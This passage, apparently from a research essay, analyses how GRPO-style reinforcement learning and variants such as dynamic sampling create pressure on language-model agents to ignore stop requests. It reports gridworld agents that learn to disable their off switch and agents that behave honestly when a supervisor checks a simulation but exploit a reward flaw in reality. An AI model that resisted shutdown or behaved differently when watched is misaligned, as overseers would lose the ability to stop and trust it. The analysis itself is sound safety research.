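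Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) states that policy gradients are not safely interruptible as they stand. This is because the update formula multiplies each token's gradient by a score based on the reward the episode actually earned, not the reward the agent would have earned if left alone. Random power failures do no harm, because they don't change the gradient's direction. But the definition of safe interruptibility covers every interruption rule, including those that depend on where the agent goes, and under such a rule a policy gradient would teach the warehouse robot to stay indoors.

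In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) argue that the difference depends on the quantity an algorithm optimizes. Leike and colleagues had explained it by whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa and policy gradients do, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation fails for the modified Sarsa, which learns about its current policy and still disregards interruptions. By their account, a method that directly maximizes the reward received in practice will take interruptions into account. Their example is evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that score well. GRPO works differently, but it also raises the reward that episodes earn in practice, so the argument applies to it.

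Even Q-learning's guarantee doesn't extend to typed stop requests. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption overrides the agent's action. When an agent receives a typed request, it reads the message as part of its situation and still chooses its own action, and complying is an ordinary action that earns 0. Q-learning would estimate the value of complying at 0 and of carrying on at s, so it would learn to carry on. Switching to a safely interruptible algorithm would therefore protect against the bias from forced interruptions, but training would still discourage compliance with stop requests.

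### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a small test of whether an agent learns to disable its own off switch. The agent moves around a grid and gets 50 points for reaching a goal, minus one point for every step. The shorter route passes through a cell where an interruption occurs half the time, and an interrupted agent has to stay there, losing a point per step, until the episode ends. A longer route takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption. In the notation above, c = 1 because the agent can't refuse the interruption, and pressing the button reduces ρ from 0.5 to 0.

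A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on which action the code recorded for its update. During an interruption, the system replaced the agent's chosen action, "left", with "up", which kept the agent in place. Rainbow disregarded the interruptions only if its update recorded "up". If the update had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails in that cell, and the interruption would have become part of the task.

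Langlois and Everitt later trained four algorithms on the same environment. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to head for the button, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not. In a second test from the gridworld suite, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but it then acts mostly at random and has more trouble reaching the goal. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it, because an algorithm that disregards outside interference with its actions also disregards damage it does to itself.

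A third environment gave the agent a subtler way to avoid being stopped. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost three points. In all 100 runs, agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so they earned less, but the supervisor kept catching them.

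These very simple experiments confirm that optimizing the received reward can teach an agent to get around an interruption when the environment offers a way. The gridworld agents started with no prior behavior and trained for a million steps or more on a single task, whereas a language-model agent starts with a strong habit of following instructions and may rarely receive a stop request. Training discourages compliance in both cases, but we can't tell from the gridworlds how much it would change a language model's behavior.

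### The objection to general arguments about shutdown

Many writers expect capable AI agents to resist shutdown even if no one rewards them for it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the main arguments for this depend on undefended assumptions. He challenges the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

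One of these arguments holds that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to keep operating. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh the benefit of continuing. Another argument rests on a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcomes of staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, yet drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to continue but, once asked, prefer to stop, either because it cares about the request or because the request is a warning that continuing would do harm.

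Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with good performance in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of these reward functions favor continuing. Thorstad answers that real models generalize, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

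None of these objections removes the pressure against compliance derived above. That pressure comes from rewarding the agent during training for continuing after a request to stop, so it doesn't depend on the agent's goals or on what it does in situations outside its training. The reward also acts on the preference that Thorstad's reply relies on, which is what the agent does after being asked to stop. Training also weakens his other reason for expecting compliance, that a request is evidence of harm ahead. The checker doesn't take requests into account, so the agent learns that ignoring one doesn't lower its reward.

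His argument does limit what we can conclude from the pressure. A coding agent that learns to finish a repair after being told to stop hasn't thereby learned to resist shutdown when lives are at stake, and other training may teach it to tell the two situations apart. Whether the habit spreads is an empirical question. If models generalize from experience, as Thorstad himself believes, some spread is plausible, since a model that has often earned rewards by ignoring requests to stop might treat a new one the same way.

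Thorstad calls proposals to include more shutdown requests in training "well-taken". The derivation implies that if the reward depends only on finishing the task, the reward for complying would have to change too, because more requests would otherwise give the model more practice at ignoring them.

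## Groups in which every episode scores zero

GRPO reinforces an agent for ignoring a stop request only if its reward differs from those of the other attempts in its group. If all eight attempts at the date repair receive the request and every agent complies, each reward equals the group's mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards neither penalize nor reinforce compliance.

### The chance that all rewards are equal

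If each of the G episodes in a group succeeds independently with probability q, all of them succeed with probability q^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G. The chance of an equal-reward group is therefore

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

An agent that receives a stop request succeeds only if it carries on and finishes the task, so q = (1 − c)s. The table applies the formula to groups of eight in which every attempt receives the request and an agent that carries on succeeds 80 percent of the time.

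| Compliance rate c | Success rate q | All-zero groups | Groups in which all eight comply | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 51.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 93.8% | 92.3% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At 90 percent compliance, about 8 percent of groups score all zeros even though at least one agent carried on, because every agent that did so failed. GRPO treats these groups exactly like groups in which no agent carried on.

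If one sibling carries on and succeeds, the group is mixed, and that sibling gets +2.65 while each of the other seven gets −0.38. At 99 percent compliance, only about one group in sixteen is mixed. If a single logit controls the decision to comply, a group with one success lowers that logit by 0.33 times the step size, while all-zero groups don't change it. In a run with only ten groups at this compliance rate, there is a 53 percent chance that none is mixed and the rewards don't affect compliance.

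The advantages are all zero only if the rewards are exactly equal. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which proposes a different way of scaling advantages, warns that they explode when the rewards in a small group are nearly the same. "Explode" is too strong, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, but tiny differences in reward do get inflated. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.001 for brevity and one of eight complying agents earns it, that agent gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if it alone had finished the repair.

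A zero advantage removes only the reward's part of the update. Many training setups also include a KL penalty, which pulls the model's probabilities toward those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL penalty dominated the update on 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. If the reference model usually complied with stop requests, such a penalty would help preserve that behavior. However, other tasks in the batch change the same weights, so compliance can drift even when every episode in every group with a stop request scores zero.

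### How often it happens

Equal-reward groups are common in ordinary training. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 800 groups of four answers from a single run training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All four rewards were equal in 69 percent of the groups. The answers were all wrong in 55 percent of the 800 groups and all correct in 14.5 percent.

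The model's average success rate was about 25 percent, from which the formula predicts that only 32 percent of groups will have equal rewards. The actual share was higher because problems differ in difficulty. The curve q^G + (1 − q)^G is lowest at q = 0.5 and bends upward toward both ends, so by Jensen's inequality, a mixture of easy and hard problems produces more equal-reward groups than a uniform set with the same average. In a run with groups of two, Nie and colleagues found that the model always failed on 57.5 percent of the problems and always succeeded on 22.5 percent, which together made 80 percent of groups equal. Equal-reward groups from the remaining problems brought the total to 90 percent, compared with the 56 percent predicted from the average success rate.

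The same would happen if compliance varied between tasks. Suppose an agent always complies on half of its tasks and complies 80 percent of the time on the other half. Its average compliance is 90 percent, but about 62 percent of its groups are all-zero, compared with 51 percent if it complied 90 percent of the time on every task.

Other measurements vary widely. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that 30 to 99 percent of the problems in each batch gave equal rewards for every attempt. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that more than half of all tokens belonged to groups with equal rewards in the middle and late stages of training. The best evidence for agents comes from *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, in which Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two models to call software tools. Up to 80 percent of their prompts gave no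 signal, but in many of these cases every attempt had succeeded. None of these studies involved stop requests.

Two studies link these groups to poor results. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-zero problems and the relative test score. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, ran 245 training configurations and found a correlation of −0.785 between the share of equal-reward groups in the first 100 steps and final accuracy. Neither correlation shows that the missing signal caused the low scores. A weak model fails more problems outright and also scores lower on tests, and He and colleagues varied model size and problem difficulty between runs.

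Generating the answers took about half of each training step in Le and colleagues' preliminary tests, so developers have good reason to want a signal from every group, and several methods provide one. Most of the measured results below come from mathematics problems and none come from stop requests, so the effects on a group in which every episode complied with one are calculated from each method's formula.

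### A fixed reference value

The simplest method ignores the siblings and uses the advantage

$$\hat A = 2r - 1$$

which is +1 for a success and −1 for a zero, whatever the rest of the group did. It amounts to a fixed baseline of 0.5 with the result doubled. This is the same rule of +1 and −1 that beat GRPO by less than a point in the SignBalance experiments. If eight agents all comply with a stop request, each gets −1.

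Nie and colleagues compared this rule with group-mean advantages on GSM8K, training for 200 steps. They call their baseline DrGRPO, but it still divides by the standard deviation, so it computes the same advantages as ordinary GRPO.

| Test and group size | Group-mean advantage | 2r − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of four | 28.4 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K, groups of eight | 81.7 | 85.8 |
| MATH-500, groups of eight | 32.3 | 29.3 |

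With groups of four, the group-mean version barely improved on the untrained model's 25.5 percent. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, and with eight answers per problem the group-mean version nearly matched the 2r − 1 version. It did better than 2r − 1 on the harder MATH-500 problems, but this is weak evidence because the three 2r − 1 runs ranged from 21.4 to 43.4 percent.

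The 45-point gap also depends heavily on how Nie and colleagues tested the models. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 81.4 percent, the group-mean version 85.3 percent, and the 2r − 1 version 93.2 percent. Much of the 45-point gap may therefore reflect whether the models finished their answers in the expected form rather than how well they could do arithmetic.

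Nie and colleagues prove that the all-zero groups push in a useful direction under this rule. Each episode in such a group is a random draw from the model's failures, so the average gradient of its log probability is ∇log(1 − q). Multiplying by the advantage of −1 and by the chance of an all-zero group gives

$$-(1-q)^G\,\nabla\log(1-q) \;=\; (1-q)^{G-1}\,\nabla q \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big[\,1-(1-q)^G\,\big]$$

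The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one episode in a group succeeds, so the all-zero groups make a success more likely next time.

In mathematics, success means a correct answer. After a stop request, the model can succeed only by ignoring the request, so the same theorem implies a pressure against compliance. In the example with s = 0.8, the all-zero groups push compliance down with a strength of (1 − q)⁷s, which is 0.45 at 90 percent compliance and 0.76 at 99 percent. These groups have no effect under GRPO.

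The total pressure on compliance from all groups together isn't higher, though. It is 2s = 1.6 under 2r − 1, compared with 1.91 under full GRPO at 90 percent compliance, but it comes from more of the groups. At 99 percent compliance, 92 percent of groups are unanimous, and under 2r − 1 each of them lowers the compliance logit by only 0.01 times the step size. Under GRPO, the pressure comes from much larger pushes in one group out of sixteen. A developer who switched to 2r − 1 would therefore lose the accidental protection that a short run gives to a highly compliant model.

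Nie and colleagues argue that the number of groups with a signal matters more than the average size of the update. They cite a weaker rule that gives each member of an all-zero group −1/G. For a typical problem, its average update is smaller than GRPO's, yet a model trained with it on groups of four scored 45.9 percent on GSM8K, against 28.4 percent with GRPO. If all eight agents in a group complied, each would get −0.125 under this rule.

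If an outage shuts down all eight attempts, GRPO makes no update, while 2r − 1 gives each episode an advantage of −1. The resulting updates average to zero because the outage had nothing to do with the agents' behavior, but they add noise that GRPO avoids.

### Penalties weighted by confidence

Le and colleagues wanted to penalize all-wrong groups without discouraging every token equally. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups as they are under GRPO. In an all-zero group, it gives each token t the advantage

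$$\hat A_t \;=\; -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k - H_t\big)$$

H_t is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at that point, the maximum is the highest entropy anywhere in the episode, and α sets the overall strength. The token where the model was most uncertain gets no penalty, and tokens it was sure of get the largest penalties. Le and colleagues argue that lines of reasoning often begin where the model is uncertain, and they want it to remain free to try those paths again.

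A group that complied with a stop request would therefore get negative advantages, and they would be most negative where the agent was most confident in agreeing to stop. Suppose that α is 0.1, that the highest entropy in the episode is 1.5, and that the agent chooses between one token for stopping and one for continuing. If it complies 99 percent of the time, its entropy at that choice is 0.06 and the stopping token gets an advantage of −0.144. If it complies half the time, the entropy is 0.69 and the advantage is −0.081.

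Although the formula singles out confident compliance, it changes a very confident model less than an undecided one, because the push on a token's logit shrinks as the model grows more certain of that token. The push is only −0.0014 for the nearly certain agent, compared with −0.040 for the undecided one.

In Le and colleagues' tests on six mathematics benchmarks, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.84 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.15 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller in a later paper, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), where adding RL-ZVP to a GRPO setup for two small Qwen3.5 models raised scores on text, image and video benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The same paper tested LENS, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it, so its penalty too would be largest for an agent that complied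 without hesitation.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy is a poor guide to whether a token is correct. Its method, which scores tokens by contrastive comparison, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average when both were trained only on equal-reward groups. Entropy is an even poorer guide to whether an agent was right to stop, because a well-trained agent should be confident when it agrees to a clear request to do so.

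### Virtual rewards

AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, adds invented rewards to an equal-reward group before computing its mean and standard deviation. These virtual rewards don't come from actual episodes, so they cause no updates of their own, but they shift the mean against which the real episodes are compared.

For an all-zero group, the virtual rewards are small positive numbers, spaced evenly up to 0.1. Adding one virtual reward to a group of eight zeros raises the mean to 0.011 and gives each real episode an advantage of −0.35. Adding eight gives each real episode −0.81. The 0.1 maximum makes practically no difference to these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If every episode in a group complied, each would therefore get a penalty about as large as if some of the others had succeeded.

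The method acts only when the share of equal-reward groups in the batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 50 percent and then adapts. It also adds more virtual rewards as that share grows. Oddly, it therefore penalizes unanimous compliance with stop requests only once compliance has become the norm. In a batch made up entirely of groups like those in the table above, at the initial threshold, nearly every group is mixed if agents comply half the time, so the method does nothing. At 90 percent compliance, the share just passes the threshold and each member of a unanimous group gets −0.73. At 99 percent, each gets −0.81.

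Across six models, AVSPO's average score on seven benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO's. He and colleagues also applied AVSPO only to all-wrong groups, which is the closest test of a penalty for all-zero groups. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6 to 63.2 percent, and the share of all-wrong groups fell from 24.8 to 9.1 percent.

However, these gains were over a weak baseline. GRPO lowered all six models' scores on GSM8K, and AVSPO mostly reduced that loss, leaving five of them below their untrained versions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 80.2 percent before training, 49.8 percent with GRPO and 59.3 percent with AVSPO.

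### Baselines from outside the group

Other methods take the baseline from the rest of the batch or from earlier attempts. The basic version of *REINFORCE++* subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. An all-zero group then gets a negative advantage whenever any other group in the batch contains a success, and the penalty for stopping grows as the agent succeeds more often on its other tasks. If all episodes are equally long, each of eight complying agents gets −1 when half the episodes in the batch succeed and −2 when 80 percent succeed.

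*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, explains a second version, which subtracts the group's own mean and then normalizes across the batch. This keeps the advantages in an all-zero group at or very close to zero. If the code averages over tokens and failed episodes run longer than successful ones, the batch mean falls slightly below zero, so subtracting it gives every token in an all-zero group a small positive advantage.

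Mistral AI chose a similar two-step design for its reasoning model. The company's report, *Magistral* (2025), compared scaling within the group, scaling within a small batch and no scaling, and found no significant difference in performance. The choice would also matter little when every episode in a group complies, because all three options start from rewards with the group's mean already subtracted.

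Nie and colleagues cite Single-stream Policy Optimization, which replaces the group mean with a running baseline, a value based on the model's earlier results on the same task. The penalty for complying would then depend on the task's history. Suppose the stored success rate is 0.8 and moves a tenth of the way toward each new result. The first agent to comply gets an advantage of −0.8, before any scaling. After ten results of zero, the stored rate and the penalty have both fallen to 0.28. If most attempts at the task run undisturbed and only a few receive a stop request, both stay near 0.8.

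Zhang and colleagues use a milder estimate of the success rate. Their method, AERO, adds one success and one failure to the observed counts, so zero successes out of eight gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.1. Each episode in that group would then get an advantage of −0.1 before any scaling. On its own, this change raised the average score of a small mathematics model only from 0.318 to 0.322.

Before falling back on that estimate, AERO samples two more attempts at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. If one succeeds, it trains on that success and one failure, with advantages of +1 and −1. In mathematics this is a search for a correct answer, but after a stop request it is a search for an agent that ignores the request. At 90 percent compliance, eight more attempts would find one 49 percent of the time.

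*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also tries to produce differing rewards within a group, by changing the sampling temperature on problems that have stopped giving a signal. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If the decision to comply depends on a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers compliance from 99 to about 95.5 percent. The share of all-zero groups then drops from 94 to 75 percent, assuming agents that ignore the request still succeed 80 percent of the time. Every additional mixed group would contain at least one agent that ignored the request.

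### When training on all-wrong groups does harm

The case for using all-zero groups isn't settled even in mathematics. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models with plain rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, which is the same rule as 2r − 1. This method did worse than GRPO, averaging 24.2 percent against 28.4 over three benchmarks for a small Llama model and 53.9 against 56.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

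To find out why, they removed different groups from the Llama model's training. Removing problems whose answers were all wrong gave the largest improvement, while removing those whose answers were all correct helped little. When they removed both, the model reached 28.5 percent, level with GRPO. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups, whose gradients they describe as noisy and misleading.

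One of their results complicates this explanation. Subtracting each group's mean reward also gives all-wrong groups an advantage of zero, yet that variant didn't improve the training reward. Removing these groups must differ in some other way from giving them zero advantage, perhaps in how it treats the remaining mixed groups.

Xiong and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both sampled four answers per problem, but their training differed in most other ways. Nie and colleagues used 7,473 grade-school problems, with four groups per training step and answers of at most 256 tokens. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems, some of them from mathematics olympiads, with 1,024 problems per round and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. If 69 percent of groups have equal rewards, then all four groups in a step have equal rewards about 23 percent of the time, so almost any additional signal could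 help. A round with 1,024 problems contains many groups with both right and wrong answers, so the all-wrong groups add less.

Difficulty probably matters too. Nie and colleagues prove that the useful part of the push is proportional to ∇q, the direction that makes success more likely. On an olympiad problem far too hard for the model, ∇q is close to zero, and penalizing one wrong answer mostly moves probability to other wrong answers. Their weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 17.4 percent both before and after training with 2r − 1, which fits this explanation.

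A stop request on a task the agent can finish differs from an olympiad problem in that the agent already knows how to earn the reward, and would have an 80 percent chance of success if it carried on. Penalizing a unanimous group would therefore clearly push the agent away from compliance. If the agent had no chance of finishing the repair, the same penalties would give it no reason to prefer carrying on, and would only add the kind of noise that Xiong and colleagues blame for their model's lower scores.

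## Dynamic sampling and the groups it keeps

Dynamic sampling discards every group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and draws another task in its place. If all eight agents comply with a request to stop the date repair, they all receive zero reward and the trainer discards the group, so the model never trains on unanimous compliance.

### DAPO's procedure

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced dynamic sampling as part of a set of changes to GRPO. They had noticed that the model solved more and more problems on every attempt as training went on. Each batch therefore held fewer groups with a signal, and the updates became noisier. Their procedure fills the batch in a loop:

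1. Draw a set of tasks and sample G answers to each.
2. Check the answers and discard every group in which all are correct or all are wrong.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer isn't full, return to step 1 with new tasks.
4. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages as in GRPO and update the model.

The second step depends on whether the answers are correct, not on their rewards. DAPO also penalizes very long answers, so a group of wrong answers can have unequal rewards. GRPO would scale up these differences into full-sized advantages, but DAPO discards the group. It would also discard a group of eight compliant agents whose rewards differed only by a small bonus for brevity.

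Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, with 512 problems per batch and 16 answers to each. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent, and four changes, including the masking of cut-off answers, brought the score to 42. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50, the largest single gain. Because they tried only one order, the result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would have added to plain GRPO. The model generated more answers per update but needed fewer updates, so training took no longer.

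### Later comparisons

Later studies found smaller gains. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks from *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026), *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The studies use different benchmarks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | GRPO | DAPO |
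|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3 | 45.9 |

The first five rows compare GRPO with DAPO as a whole, so dynamic sampling accounts for only part of each difference. The last row comes closer to isolating its effect, because Xiong and colleagues used DAPO's wider clipping range in every run.

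Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without dynamic sampling on the Countdown game, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model generated eight answers per puzzle. Dynamic sampling didn't improve accuracy, and it increased the computing time of each step by more than 25 percent. The best model in the study was trained using DAPO without dynamic sampling.

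Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct answers to a problem, so that the best wrong answer gets a positive advantage. This doesn't fit the procedure that Yu and colleagues published, which discards whole groups and always compares an answer with all the others in its group. Lian's measurements still show that the eight-point gain on AIME doesn't carry over to every model and task. None of these studies included stop requests, so the claims about them below are derived from the procedure.

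### Stop requests and power failures in the filtered batch

If every attempt in a group receives a stop request, dynamic sampling keeps the group only when at least one agent continues and succeeds while another earns zero. Every compliant agent in the batch therefore gets a negative advantage, while another agent in its group gets a positive one for ignoring the same request.

The filtered batch also misrepresents the model's behavior. If the agent complies 99 percent of the time and succeeds 80 percent of the time when it carries on, only 87 percent of the episodes in the kept groups are compliant. A developer who measured compliance on the training batch would conclude that the model ignores requests 13 times as often as it does.

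Dynamic sampling makes little difference when only one of eight attempts receives the request. If that agent complies, the group is almost always mixed, because at least one of the other seven succeeds.

The effect of a power failure depends on how many attempts it ends. If it ends all eight attempts in a group, the trainer discards the group and loses only the computing time. But if it ends one attempt and the other seven succeed, the trainer keeps a group it would otherwise have discarded. In the extreme case, the model has mastered every task and 1 percent of attempts lose power. About 7.7 percent of groups then contain a zero, and dynamic sampling builds the entire batch from them. Every zero in that batch comes from a power failure, so the update is pure noise, and it is typically 3.6 times as large as the update from a GRPO batch of the same size.

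### Gan and colleagues' theorem

Gan and colleagues calculated how dynamic sampling changes the average advantage on a single task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average advantage of a failure is multiplied by α⁻ and that of a success by α⁺:

$$\alpha^- \;=\; \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}} \qquad\qquad \alpha^+ \;=\; \frac{1}{1-p^{\,G-1}}$$

When an attempt fails, the other G − 1 attempts in its group all fail too with probability (1 − p)^(G−1), and GRPO then gives it an advantage of zero. Dynamic sampling removes these zeros, which makes the average advantage of the remaining failures more negative. With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, this multiplies the average advantage by 1.92 for failures and by almost exactly 1 for successes. With groups of 16, the factor for failures drops to 1.26.

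For a model that complies with 99 percent of stop requests, p is 0.008 and the factor for failures is 18.3. A compliant agent's average GRPO advantage is −0.02 across all groups but −0.38 across the groups that dynamic sampling keeps.

When dynamic sampling discards other groups, the advantages within a mixed group don't change and still add up to zero. Gan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that on hard problems, dynamic sampling teaches a model to avoid its observed mistakes rather than to build on its rare successes.

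Their theorem also covers only the failures that remain after dynamic sampling. With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, 52 percent of failures fall in mixed groups. The average penalty on these failures is 1.92 times the average over all failures. Since 0.52 × 1.92 ≈ 1, the total penalty for each task drawn is unchanged.

### One common factor

The same cancellation applies to a whole batch. Let d(x) be the share of task x among the tasks drawn, m(x) the probability that its group is mixed, and g(x) the average update from its groups, counting the equal-reward groups as zero. Let m̄ be the average of m(x) over all tasks drawn. Under dynamic sampling, the contribution of task x to the average update is

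$$\underbrace{\frac{d(x)\,m(x)}{\bar m}}_{\text{share of kept groups}} \times \underbrace{\frac{g(x)}{m(x)}}_{\text{average update per kept group}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\bar m}\; d(x)\,g(x)$$

Plain GRPO gives d(x)g(x). A task that rarely produces a mixed group has a larger average update when it does, but it also appears in the batch less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only the factor 1/m̄ remains, and it is the same for every task.

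Suppose a tenth of the tasks contain a stop request, the agent complies 99 percent of the time, and a third of the groups on ordinary tasks are mixed. The table compares two updates with 1,000 groups each.

| | GRPO | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks drawn | 1,000 | 3,266 |
| Mixed groups from ordinary tasks | 300 | 980 |
| Mixed groups from stop-request tasks | 6 | 20 |
| Equal-reward groups in the batch | 694 | 0 |
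| Stop requests as a share of mixed groups | 2% | 2% |

Dynamic sampling packs the groups with mixed rewards, which provide the training signal, into fewer batches. If the model's behavior didn't change during one pass through the training set, it would train on the same mixed groups with or without dynamic sampling.

The derivation assumes that the trainer replaces discarded tasks with new ones from the same pool and fills the batch in the order it drew them. If it instead takes whichever groups finish first, it favors tasks with short episodes. A mixed stop-request group would then tend to be left out of the batch, because at least one of its agents worked through to the end.

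A training run on the mathematics model *Confucius3-Math* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how large the common factor can be. Dynamic sampling there generated "up to 3 to 9 times more samples" for each batch. Some of the surplus consisted of mixed groups that no longer fitted into the batch, so these figures are better read as an upper limit on 1/m̄ than as an estimate. (Wu and colleagues later saved those extra groups for the next batch, which improved the model's score by up to three percentage points for the same amount of training data.)

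Yu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. A constant factor in the gradient therefore largely cancels, so even a factor of nine wouldn't make the model learn nine times as fast. The remaining benefit is a higher signal-to-noise ratio. If noise dominates the gradients, this ratio improves by the square root of the factor, or between 1.7 and 3 for factors of 3 to 9. The measured benefits may vary so much partly because a run with few equal-reward groups has little to gain.

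Stop requests have the same relative weight as before, but a run with a fixed number of updates now includes more of them. At 99 percent compliance, if a GRPO run has ten stop-request groups, there is a 53 percent chance that none of them is mixed. With the proportions in the table, dynamic sampling would draw about 33 such groups in the same number of updates, which lowers that chance to 12 percent.

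The cancellation also fails for a KL penalty, which applies to equal-reward groups as well as mixed ones. DAPO has no such penalty, but a developer could combine one with dynamic sampling. At 99 percent compliance, the trainer would discard about fifteen of every sixteen stop-request groups, along with their pull toward the original model's behavior, but keep every group that pushes against compliance. The penalty on other tasks might still limit how far the weights move, but the direct protection on stop requests would shrink to about a sixteenth for each task drawn.

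### Bias after conditioning on mixed groups

Yang and colleagues describe the same selection effect as a bias. They compare the group's mean reward, which GRPO uses as its baseline, with the model's true success rate p. Across all groups the two are equal on average, and the paper says so explicitly. Across mixed groups alone, the average baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{group mean}\mid\text{mixed}\big] \;=\; \frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

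With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the average success rate in mixed groups is 0.176. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its mean can't be lower than 0.125, even on a very hard task where the model succeeds only 0.8 percent of the time. On easy tasks the mean is too low instead, because every mixed group has at least one failure.

From this they conclude that GRPO gives too little credit to successes on hard tasks and too small a penalty to failures on easy ones. Judging by their own formulas, however, most of this happens because the group mean includes the episode's own reward, which scales every advantage by 7/8 regardless of difficulty. At p = 0.1, for example, a success in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.79 before division by the standard deviation, compared with an ideal value of 0.9, and almost all of the shortfall comes from this scaling.

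Conditioning on mixed groups mainly changes the average advantage of failures on hard tasks, which is −0.168 in mixed groups and −0.0875 across all groups. The ratio is 1.92, the same factor that Gan and colleagues found.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the trainer is trying to estimate. The baseline in a mixed group is a biased estimate of p, but the expected update still has the right proportions. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected sum over a group is

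$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\Big] \;=\; (G-1)\,\nabla p$$

where r̄ is the group mean and π_i is the probability of episode i. Equal-reward groups contribute nothing to this sum, so the mixed groups supply all of it, and the factor G − 1 is the same for every task. If a trainer discarded equal-reward groups and used the true p as the baseline in the rest, the expected sum would instead be

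$$G\,\nabla p\,\big[\,1-p(1-p)^{G-1}-(1-p)\,p^{\,G-1}\,\big]$$

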